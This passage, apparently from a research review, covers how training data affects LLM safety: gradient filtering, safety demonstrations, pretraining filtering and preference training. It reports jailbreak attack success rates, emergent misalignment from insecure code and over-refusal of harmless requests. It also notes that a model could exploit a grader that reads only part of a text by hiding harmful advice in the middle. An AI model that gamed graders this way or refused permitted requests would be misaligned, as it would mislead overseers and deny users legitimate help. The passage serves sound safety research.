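Most of these tests used at most 10,000 examples. In October 2026, *Follow the Gradient* by Reddy, Abbas and colleagues applied gradient filtering to all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3's supervised fine-tuning data. The researchers work at DatologyAI, which sells data curation.

To reduce computation, the researchers used a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and computed gradients only for its last four blocks of layers. They compressed each gradient into a short list of numbers and compared it with gradients from 43,469 examples with unsafe replies. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 processors. The researchers then removed the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe ones, about 188,000, and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu.

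The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on SafeTulu and on four other versions of the data. They ran each training three times and tested the models with GCG, an automated attack that tries to get past refusals. The table shows the average attack success rates:

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All of Tulu 3** | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% |
| **20% removed at random** | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
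| **20% removed by a model judge** | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| **20% removed by He and colleagues' score** | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% |
| **SafeTulu** | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% |

SafeTulu reduced attack success by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the judge made little difference. In a second attack test, ActorBreaker, SafeTulu's improvement over the full dataset was smaller, at 3 to 7 points.

The filtered models achieved this without refusing everything. In a test of over-refusal, models trained on the full dataset refused 50% to 71% of harmless requests, and those trained on SafeTulu refused 51% to 67%. Their scores for general knowledge, maths, coding and medicine mostly stayed close to those of the unfiltered models.

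Gradient filtering has a smaller advantage when each method removes the share of data that suits it best. For Llama 3.2 1B, the judge's lowest attack success rate was 35.0%, after removing 10% of the data, and the gradient filter's was 30.3%, after removing 20%. When each method removed 40%, the rates rose to 43.0% for the judge and 39.0% for the gradient filter.

Ties in the judge's scores may explain why it did badly when removing 20% of the dataset. It scored each example with a whole number from 0 to 5, and the researchers broke ties at random. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven different groups of examples, including maths, code and science. Such similar rates suggest that the judge gave nearly all of these examples a 0 and that the cut-off fell among the zeros. In that case, it found something wrong with only about 5% of the dataset, and chance decided most of the other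 removals. This explanation is inferred from the removal rates. Reddy and colleagues instead suggest that the judge ran out of damaging examples and began to remove ones that supported safety.

On a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, the judge's filtering came closer to matching SafeTulu against the GCG attack. The attack succeeded 11.7% of the time after training on the full dataset, 8.7% after the judge's filtering and 7.0% with SafeTulu. But the ActorBreaker attack succeeded slightly more often after the judge's filtering (43.3%) than after training on the full dataset (41.7%). With SafeTulu, it succeeded 37.7% of the time.

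The two filters also differed on real user conversations. The judge removed 28.2% of the WildChat examples, well above its overall rate of 20%, while the gradient filter removed 18.7%. By the gradient filter's measure, these conversations were no more likely than the rest of the dataset to weaken safety.

### What the removed examples have in common

Reddy and colleagues looked for patterns in the examples that the gradient filter removed. In one set of maths solutions, the filter was more likely to remove those in which a program had failed with an error message. Elsewhere it tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function and arithmetic word problems. It more often kept problems that needed algebra or several steps of modelling. One removed WildChat conversation consisted of "hi" and a standard greeting from the chatbot.

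A possible explanation is that short, direct exchanges teach the model to comply immediately. The researchers call these patterns "suggestive rather than established" because they did not remove one kind of example at a time and retrain the model to see what changed.

Other studies found different patterns. The examples that LARF ranked highest in Alpaca had replies of about 350 tokens, compared with an average of 138, and more than half consisted of separate points. DataShield also gave high scores to long replies, especially to open-ended questions and brainstorming requests. Reddy and colleagues' filter was clearly more likely to remove shorter examples in six of the 11 largest parts of Tulu 3, but the WildChat conversations it removed were longer than average. These differences make it hard to write a simple filtering rule. A developer who deleted every list or every short answer would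 lose a lot of useful data and might not make the model safer.

### When scores fail to transfer

Ideally, a developer would compute the scores once with a small model and reuse them for any other model. This worked reasonably well for SafeTulu, where scores from one small Qwen model also helped with Llama and Olmo. He et al. had more mixed results. The 100 Alpaca examples they selected with Llama 2 7B raised Gemma 7B's harmful rate to 49.3%, compared with 34.2% for random examples, a much smaller difference than in Llama 2 itself.

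Emergent misalignment was harder to trace. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of Betley's 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar secure ones with the gradients of harmful answers from a misaligned model. They measured how often a randomly chosen insecure program scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one, where guessing would give 50%.

The insecure program scored higher 86.5% of the time in a misaligned Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a misaligned Qwen model. In the original models, before any training on insecure code, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%. The method could therefore help explain the misalignment after it appeared, but it would not have given a reliable warning before training.

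The method could also fail when the answers came from a different model. When the misaligned Qwen model processed harmful answers written by Mistral, the insecure program scored higher only 24.7% of the time, so a filter based on these scores would mostly have removed the secure code. With the models swapped, the method still worked well, and the insecure program scored higher 83.2% of the time.

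### Why attacks still succeed after filtering

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists safety among the core skills its models were meant to learn. The fine-tuning data already had two sets of safety examples, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which include the chatbot declining harmful requests. The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.5 on six safety tests, compared with 75.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

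The gradient filter removed 39.4% of the first set and 41.0% of the second, about twice its rate for the dataset as a whole. It may have removed so many because, unlike He and colleagues' score, it did not subtract an example's similarity to safe replies. The three small SafeTulu models still learned from the remaining 60% or so of these examples. Even with safety examples in the data and the most suspicious fifth of the dataset removed, supervised fine-tuning left these models vulnerable to the GCG attack, which succeeded between 30% and 41% of the time.

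## What safety demonstrations add that filtering cannot

Even if a filter removed every harmful example from the instruction data, people would still ask the model for harmful things, and the data would contain no examples of how to reply. Developers therefore add safety demonstrations, which pair a harmful or borderline request with a good reply. Training on these pairs is a form of safety fine-tuning.

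A model acquires most of its harmful knowledge in pretraining, and instruction tuning then teaches it to comply with requests in general. Removing bad examples from the instruction data does not teach it which requests to refuse, and a filter that removes toxic requests also removes the good replies to them.

### Why a model complies without harmful examples

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model before any instruction tuning. They turned harmful requests into unfinished passages, and the model completed 44% of them harmfully. Filtering the user conversations used for instruction tuning could not have prevented this, because the model had not yet been trained on them.

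In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early Meta base model, on general-purpose instructions from Alpaca. They then read its replies to 50 malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe. One of the 50 asked for ways to make money while breaking the law. Several popular open models fine-tuned on other general-purpose datasets also complied with unsafe instructions. Alpaca contains some harmful examples, but it should have much less abuse and explicit role-play than real chat logs because a language model wrote it.

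When researchers asked LLaMA for its opinion with questions such as "Do you think that violence against women is a migrants issue?", it usually gave a safe answer. When they told it to write a reason why violence against women is a migrants issue, it was much more likely to comply. This suggests that the model had the right information but that its training had not taught it to decline the instruction. The researchers phrased nearly all the opinion questions in the same way, so other wordings might give a smaller difference.

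Models trained on user conversations can accidentally learn to refuse harmful requests. Vicuna refuses to answer "How can I kill someone?", and Bianchi and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the ChatGPT refusals in its ShareGPT data. They also tested Guanaco, which was fine-tuned on conversations from the volunteer project Open Assistant. It gave 24 unsafe replies out of 50, compared with 44 for Alpaca. A filter that deleted every conversation with a harmful request would have deleted the refusals that probably made Guanaco safer than Alpaca.

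This comparison is only suggestive, because Guanaco's other training data and standing instructions also differed. The accidental demonstrations were also not enough to stop Guanaco from giving harmful help. It often warned that an act such as buying a gun without a licence might be illegal, and then suggested ways to do it.

### Adding safety examples to LLaMA

Bianchi and colleagues measured the effect of safety demonstrations by adding between 100 and 2,000 of them to 20,000 Alpaca examples and training LLaMA 7B on each mixture. They repeated much of the experiment with LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B and got similar results.

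Adding as few as 100 safety examples made replies less harmful, as measured by OpenAI's moderation tool and a model trained to score harmfulness from 0 to 4. Adding 500 to 1,000, which the researchers summarize as about 3% safety data, was enough for a substantial improvement. The researchers also compared replies by hand without knowing which model had written them, and they judged the models with 500 and 2,000 safety examples safer than the original.

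The model's general abilities hardly changed. The table gives the win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, and the score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions:

| Safety examples added | Share of training data | AlpacaEval | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0% | 30.2% | 77.2% |
| **100** | 0.5% | 31.2% | 76.9% |
| **300** | 1.5% | 31.8% | 77.2% |
| **500** | 2.4% | 34.2% | 77.1% |
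| **1,000** | 4.8% | 30.8% | 77.2% |
| **1,500** | 7.0% | 33.5% | 77.3% |
| **2,000** | 9.1% | 33.0% | 77.1% |

The main side effect was over-refusal, which these tests did not reveal. Another test used 50 harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples wrongly refused or gave an overcautious reply to more than half of these questions.

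Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Suppose the word "kill" appears in 100 requests that the model should refuse and in only two that it should answer. A model that refuses whenever it sees the word will be right 98% of the time, so training will do little to teach it a subtler rule. If the developer adds 100 harmless requests about killing weeds, killing time and killing a frozen computer program, the same rule will be right only about half the time, and the model will have to use the rest of the sentence to tell which requests to refuse.

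The form of the requests in the safety data mattered too. Models trained only on questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", were more likely to comply with harmful instructions than models trained on instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." A mixture of the two worked about as well as instructions alone. Real user requests could therefore be useful in safety data because they come in many forms.

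The experiment used small models from 2023 and plainly worded requests, and the researchers expected skilled attackers to get past the refusals. It also did not compare safety demonstrations with better filtering. Despite these limits, it shows that adding a few hundred safety demonstrations to mostly harmless data can greatly change how a model handles harmful requests.

### How to build a safety example

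Bianchi and colleagues started with 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe reply, usually a refusal. The researchers then reviewed the replies. They did not use the original replies in the dataset the questions came from, because many complied with the request.

Poor safety demonstrations can teach a model to refuse badly. Bianchi and colleagues tested MPT-7B-Chat, whose training data included another set of conversations about harmful requests. It often replied "I'm not sure what you're asking" to clear requests, and such replies were common in its training data. This reply avoids the immediate harm, but it does not explain why the chatbot will not help, and the user may rephrase the question.

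Maini and colleagues gave more detailed rules to the model that wrote their refusals. A reply had to acknowledge the request without judging the user, say clearly that it could not help and briefly explain why. Where possible, it also had to offer a constructive alternative. The next step is to write a harmless request that resembles the harmful one, along with a helpful answer. These invented examples show the parts together:

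| Harmful request | Good reply | Harmless look-alike | Good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"How do I read my girlfriend's messages without her knowing?"** | Declines, explains that this would invade her privacy, and suggests how to talk to her about his worries. | "How do I stop my ex from reading my messages?" | Explains how to change passwords and sign out of other devices. |
| **"Write me a fake doctor's note so I can skip work."** | Declines to forge the note and offers to write a request for a day off. | "Write my boss a note saying I'm ill and seeing a doctor." | Writes the note. |
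| **"How do I poison next door's dog?"** | Declines and suggests ways to deal with the barking. | "My dog ate chocolate. Is it poisonous?" | Says that it can be and explains when to call a vet. |

The first two replies in the second column help with a legitimate need behind the request. A model would not learn to do this from a dataset of flat refusals or from a filtered dataset with no such requests.

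Automatic methods can leave gaps in the safety data. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a system that keeps a harmful request only if it can generate an acceptable refusal, so the training data lack demonstrations for requests that fail this check. To fill these gaps, the researchers tried generating the reply again while steering the model more strongly towards refusal, and they tried attaching a general refusal that did not mention the topic. The study also describes harmless counterparts to the harmful requests as essential for preventing the model from refusing to discuss a whole topic, but these can be scarcer or less reliable than the refusals.

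### The amount and kind of safety data

More recent studies suggest that finding the right number of safety examples is not enough to solve over-refusal. *DataRx* (2026) mixed different amounts of safety data into maths training for three chat models. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests. With one safety dataset, a small number of examples greatly reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers suggest that the examples covered too few kinds of risk, so the model may have learned their particular patterns instead of a general boundary.

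The content of the reply also affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared three kinds of reply to harmful requests: a statement of refusal, an explanation of why the request is a problem, and both together. For the request to poison a dog, the first might be "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and the second "Poisoning an animal causes terrible suffering and is a crime." Models trained only on explanations wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than the others, whether training used 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples. This may be because an explanation has to fit the particular request, while a standard apology can follow anything that sounds dangerous.

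Choosing the right harmless examples can help more than adding many ordinary ones. For instance, even a large set of recipes would not teach a model that it may answer a question about rat poison. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) identified features of harmful training requests that models came to associate with refusal, then added harmless requests with the same features. This gave a better balance between safety and helpfulness than adding general Alpaca examples, which often left models refusing many harmless requests.

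*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) notes that Bianchi and colleagues' data included no examples meant to prevent over-refusal. It also describes a large newer dataset that trains models on both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Training on both improved safety while limiting over-refusal, but the dataset's size made training expensive. The study instead uses a model's internal features to select a smaller, more varied set. Over-refusal remains common, and the study calls it unresolved.

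### Deleting a conversation or rewriting the reply

When a filter flags a harmful request in a chat log, the developer can either delete the conversation or keep the request and replace the reply. In the earlier stalking example, the new reply could decline to help the man find his former partner but still respond to his distress at being blocked.

Suppose a model answers a request harmfully with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.3 and says something else with probability 0.1. If the developer deletes a toxic conversation about this request from the training data, these probabilities depend entirely on what the model learns from the rest of the data. Ordinary instruction tuning may even make the harmful answer more likely. If the developer instead trains the model on good refusals and raises their probability to 0.8, only 0.2 is left for all other replies, including harmful ones.

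The two choices have different costs:

| | Delete the conversation | Keep the request and rewrite the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on this request** | The model gets no direct training on how to answer it. | The model learns to refuse or to help safely. |
| **Work** | Almost none once the filter has flagged it. | A capable model must write a reply, and people should check a sample. |
| **Over-refusal** | The developer may lose harmless requests that the filter flagged by mistake. | Too many refusals may make the model overcautious. |
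| **Privacy** | Personal details disappear with the conversation. | The developer has to remove personal details separately. |

Rewriting takes extra care in long conversations. If the new reply refuses to help the man find his former partner, his next message, "Thanks, which of her friends should I check first?", no longer makes sense. The developer would have to end the conversation after the refusal or rewrite the rest of it.

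Rewriting every flagged conversation could also produce too many refusals. At least one of two tools flagged about 10% of user turns in WildChat. If a developer trained only on WildChat and answered all of these turns with refusals, the share of refusals would be close to the 9.1% that made LLaMA refuse or hedge on more than half of the harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A refusal may also be the wrong reply to many flagged messages, which are sexual or rude but don't ask for anything dangerous. A sensible developer would rewrite a varied selection, answer the harmless requests normally and delete most of the rest, including repeated copies of popular trick prompts.

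The most direct evidence on correcting data instead of deleting it comes from preference training. In the Goodfire experiment described earlier, swapping the preferred and rejected replies in suspicious pairs reduced harmful replies more than removing the pairs did. The difference could be larger or smaller for demonstrations, which contain no rejected reply to swap.

### Filtering before pretraining

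If harmful knowledge comes mainly from pretraining data, perhaps developers should filter that data more thoroughly and rely less on demonstrations. *Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence for this view. The researchers removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance on one test of this knowledge, and they did no worse in unrelated subjects.

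The lack of knowledge was also hard to reverse. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. One of those safeguards also quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Filtering can keep dangerous facts out of a model, while demonstrations of refusal leave the knowledge in the model, where later training may make it available again.

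The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. When researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, they answered well. A chatbot that can search the web would often encounter such passages. Adding a safeguard that disrupted the model's processing of such text made it much worse at using the passage, so filtering still had to be combined with another form of protection.

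Most harmful requests in chat logs do not require rare facts. For example, a model that can write a firm letter can also write a threatening one. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works well for precise knowledge from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. This hypothesis fits the results so far, but the researchers did not test it directly. Their models also had no instruction tuning, so the experiment does not show how a filtered chatbot would handle harmful requests.

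Filtering out toxic language can harm a model in ways that demonstrations would then have to make up for. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on differently filtered web text. Stricter toxicity filters made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognizing toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task. The models that recognized toxicity best were trained on data with the least toxic pages removed. The strictest filter also lowered performance on question-answering tests by an average of 2.7%, perhaps partly because it left only 61% of the data. A model that recognizes toxicity less well may be harder to teach which requests to refuse, but the study did not test refusals.

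Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether some toxic pretraining data could make later safety training more effective. They trained models with about one billion parameters on clean web text and added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of clean text the same. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of prompts, many of which contained hostile remarks about minorities:

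| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| **Supervised fine-tuning** | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| **Preference training (DPO)** | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| **Weak steering of internal activity** | 36.30 | 16.25 |

The 4chan data made the untreated model more toxic but also made its toxicity easier to reduce. Li and colleagues found that the model represented toxicity more distinctly internally, which may help later training suppress it. This weakens the case for removing all toxic text from pretraining. It gives less support to safety demonstrations, because the benefit after supervised fine-tuning was under two points and the fine-tuning used general instruction data, not a dedicated set of safety examples.

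Li and colleagues' result with 4chan posts does not justify leaving harmful replies in chat logs. In pretraining, the posts taught the model what toxic language looks like, and later training taught it to avoid that language. A harmful reply in instruction data instead teaches the model to give that reply to users. The experiments also used very small models, and beyond a certain amount, more 4chan data made toxicity harder to reduce.

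### Putting good examples into pretraining

Maini and colleagues tested several ways of treating harmful web pages before pretraining. They scored each page from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the harm. One such page offered a postcard of a lynching, and the rewrite was a conversation in which a parent explained to a child what had happened and why it was wrong. The researchers turned the worst pages into conversations with refusals, and then turned the conversations into articles about the ethics of the subject.

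Every model in the comparison also had instruction tuning with safety examples. At that point, the model with ordinary pretraining and the one with the safer data both complied with few harmful requests. The researchers then trained the models on maths problems and tested them again, because even harmless training can weaken refusals. They report the results as attack success rates, but the measure is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled:

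| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled after maths training |
|---|---|
| **Original web pages** | 38.8% |
| **Only pages with a score of 0** | 43.8% |
| **Pages with a score of 0, plus rewritten pages** | 33.6% |
| **The above, plus refusals** | 25.1% |
| **The above, plus ethics articles** | 20.0% |

Deleting everything that was not completely safe gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues think the model had seen too little harmful content to learn how to respond to it. Having less data may also have contributed, and the five-point gap could be partly chance. Each addition of good examples then lowered the rate. The rewritten pages gave the biggest improvement, about 10 points, and the refusals cut the rate by another 8.5.

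These results support teaching by example, but they weaken the claim that all of it should happen during fine-tuning. Refusals in pretraining made the model's later safety training more durable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found that adding synthetic text to pretraining can improve a model's behaviour and that this complements later training. Its method did not clearly require developers to filter the rest of the data for safety. A team that fine-tunes somebody else's base model on user conversations cannot change the pretraining data, so it has to add demonstrations later.

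### An analogy from hacking skills

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the training data of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit the model's hacking ability. A version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

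The company's Kimi site describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on coding and many other tasks. General programming skill may explain most of the remaining improvement, since finding a flaw to exploit takes much of the same knowledge as finding one to fix. Similarly, a chatbot can learn to write convincing letters from thousands of honest ones and then use that skill for a scam, even if a filter has removed every scam letter.

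The analogy is imperfect because Moonshot's test measured whether the model could exploit software flaws, while refusal training mainly changes whether a model agrees to do so. A hospital's security team may need help testing its own server, and a criminal may ask for the same help to break into it. Removing data makes the model less able to help either of them. Demonstrations can teach it to look for signs of permission and respond accordingly, though a criminal can still lie about who owns the server.

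## What preference and reinforcement learning add after demonstrations

A demonstration shows a model one good reply to a request, but not what is wrong with the replies it would otherwise have given, including habits it may have learned from harmful examples that the filters missed. Preference training makes bad replies less likely as well as good ones more likely, so a developer can correct a bad habit without finding the examples that caused it. It can also make a model less safe if it rewards the wrong behavior.

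### What each kind of training changes

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the probability of bad replies only indirectly, by raising the probability of good ones. In the earlier example of a man who demands help frightening a former partner, training on one good refusal lowers the probability of other replies in general, including both drafts of the threats and equally good refusals in different words.

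In preference training, the developer can have the model answer the man's request for threats several times. If two replies draft the threats and two decline, training can make the first two less likely and the other two more likely. This works best when the model itself wrote the replies, because lowering the probability of a reply it would never write achieves little.

Lambert and colleagues built part of Tulu 3's preference data by having their fine-tuned model and other models answer the same prompts, then labeling the answers through pairwise comparisons. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues instead paired a stronger model's replies with a weaker model's. Such pairs can teach general quality, but they don't directly target the trained model's own mistakes.

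### The RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gives each reply $y$ to a request $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$, which is a number that says how good the reply is. The standard objective is to find the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]
$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own replies. The second penalizes moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without it, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

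The best possible solution multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$
\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}
$$

Suppose the model has only two replies to the man, drafting the threats with probability 0.8 and declining with probability 0.2. The threats earn a reward of 0 and the refusal earns 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the refusal's weight becomes $0.2\times e^{2}$, or 1.48, while the weight of the threats stays at 0.8. After rescaling, the model declines with probability 0.65. With a weaker penalty, $\beta=0.25$, that probability would be 0.93, and with a stronger one, $\beta=1$, it would be 0.40.

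### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward and learns from pairs of replies. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
$$

Each fraction compares a reply's current probability with its probability before training. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of the refusal from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers that of the threats from 0.8 to 0.2, the loss with $\beta=0.5$ falls to 0.22.

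The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies. Because a real model can produce many other replies, the loss can fall even as the refusal becomes less likely. If the probability of the refusal fell to 0.1 and that of the threats fell to 0.01, the loss would be lower still, at 0.15. The remaining probability of 0.89 would go to replies outside the pair, which could include a politer version of the threats.

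A model can also score well during training without changing its behavior. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that complied with harmful requests. In one, the researchers paired good refusals with the model's own harmful replies. Training accuracy was almost perfect, but the model still refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The researchers blame the model's strong tendency to comply and the small number of pairs.

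The attempt used $\beta=0.1$ and reached a margin of 1.0. If the margin is the quantity inside $\sigma$, as is usual, training made the refusal about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) more likely relative to the harmful reply. But if the refusal had started out a million times less likely than the harmful reply, it would still be about 45 times less likely after training.

The researchers made these attempts before giving the model safety demonstrations. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when every reply the model tries is harmful, because it has no better reply to reward. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by adding safety instructions to the prompt during training, so that the model would produce some safe replies. Giving the model demonstrations before reinforcement learning serves the same purpose.

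### Where the reward comes from

In the original form of RLHF, people see two replies and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score, and the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

$$
P(A\succ B)=\sigma\left(r_A-r_B\right)
$$

If response A scores 2 points higher than response B, there is an 88% chance that the person prefers A. People's choices can reflect considerations that are hard to write down, but collecting those choices is slow and expensive, and people disagree about borderline requests.

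Developers can also write rules and have a language model grade replies against them. Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, has a model compare replies using a list of written principles, which replaces many of the comparisons people would otherwise make.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI combined two graders for GPT-5. One scores safety, $s$, from 0 to 1 against a written policy for the kind of request. The other scores helpfulness, $h$, also from 0 to 1, and counts good alternatives and clear explanations as help. The reward is their product:

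$$
r=h\cdot s
$$

OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but no practical instructions. If a user asked about this, the rewards might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steps for breaking into a particular car** | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **"I can't help with that."** | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| **Overview with one detail too many** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
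| **Overview, with advice on protecting a car** | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A reward based only on whether the model refused could not distinguish between the last two replies. Multiplying the scores prevents any amount of helpfulness from offsetting a severe violation and gives a flat refusal a low reward.

Some rewards have nothing to do with safety. In the last stage of Tulu 3's training, the model earned a fixed reward when a program confirmed that it had solved a maths problem or followed a precise instruction, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. This kind of training can change how a model handles harmful requests, but the reward doesn't favour safe changes over unsafe ones.

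### How errors in the data return

Preference training can teach harmful habits again if the labels favour harmful replies. Suppose people compare the threats with the refusal many times, and some of them mark the threats as better. A reward model that fits these labels exactly will give the refusal a lead of $\log\left((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\right)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels. In the earlier example, with $\beta=0.5$ and a model that initially declines 20% of the time, the outcome would be:

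| Wrong labels | Refusal's lead in reward | Chance of declining after training |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 2.20 | 95% |
| **30%** | 0.85 | 58% |
| **50%** | 0 | 20% |
| **60%** | −0.41 | 10% |

A few random errors do little harm, but errors are rarely spread evenly. A dataset with 5% wrong labels overall could have 60% wrong labels for one kind of request, such as crude jokes about real people. The mislabelled pairs that Goodfire found in Ai2's preference data were often concentrated in particular kinds of request.

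Preference data that always ranks a strong model's response above a weak model's could reward compliance with harmful requests, even if nobody mislabels a pair. For example, if a user asks for threatening messages and the strong model writes them while the weak model refuses, training on that pair rewards writing the threats.

User ratings are risky for a similar reason. The man who wanted the threats would probably give them a thumbs-up and give a refusal a thumbs-down. On harmful requests, ratings could be worse than random labels. A developer could discard those ratings, but would need a filter to find the harmful requests, and the politely worded ones it missed would keep their misleading ratings.

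Automatic graders are also fallible. The ones that Latif and colleagues used received only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of a long text, so they could miss harmful advice in the middle. Training against such a grader could reward a model for putting harmful advice there. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got worse results when they selected training examples of an AI acting on its own with a reward model than with a model judge. They think the reward model was bad at recognising good behaviour in this unfamiliar setting.

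### Safety before and after this stage

Ai2 publishes its models after each stage of training, so researchers can measure what each stage changes. The table shows Tulu 3's average score on six safety tests, where higher is safer:

| Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8 billion parameters** | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| **70 billion** | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
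| **405 billion** | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO lowered the safety score at every size. The smallest model still learned from the preference data, since its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, rose from 12.4 to 33.5 during the same stage. Safety prompts made up about 15% of the prompts Lambert and colleagues collected for preference training, compared with 12% for SFT, so a shortage of them does not explain the drop. The kinds of responses the labels rewarded may have mattered more.

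Latif and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Olmo 3 7B. They gave each version 440 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, and a model judge checked the answers. They tested both the Instruct version and the Think version, which reasons before it answers. The harmful rates were:

| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
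|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| **After SFT** | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| **After reinforcement learning** | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Most of the improvement came from SFT. DPO then raised the harmful rate in both versions, and reinforcement learning afterward lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The Instruct version's overall change on SORRY-Bench was about four prompts, which could be chance, but its harmful answers on AILuminate rose from about 58 to 118.

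Ai2 also released versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. On SORRY-Bench, the base model had a harmful rate of 39.0%, while these versions ranged from 10.3% for one trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for one trained on general tasks. Even the safest of them was less safe than either version trained on demonstrations. The versions also differed in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence that demonstrations are necessary.

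*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, also found that models acquire most of their safety during instruction tuning. The study used 91,642 demonstrations of how to handle harmful requests but only 1,758 preference pairs for such requests.

Average scores can miss a benefit of preference training. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) tested how examples of an AI complying with harmless requests affected Olmo 3.1 32B's response to harmful ones. After SFT alone, the model complied with more harmful requests as the number of harmless examples grew. After DPO, the number of examples made little difference, and reinforcement learning lowered the overall compliance rate further. The researchers think that refusal was still tied to the model's general willingness to cooperate after SFT, and that the later stages separated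 the two.

More training on demonstrations may not improve the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), extra SFT did not improve it, and the learning rate mattered more than the amount of training or the choice of examples.

### OpenAI's test of safe completions

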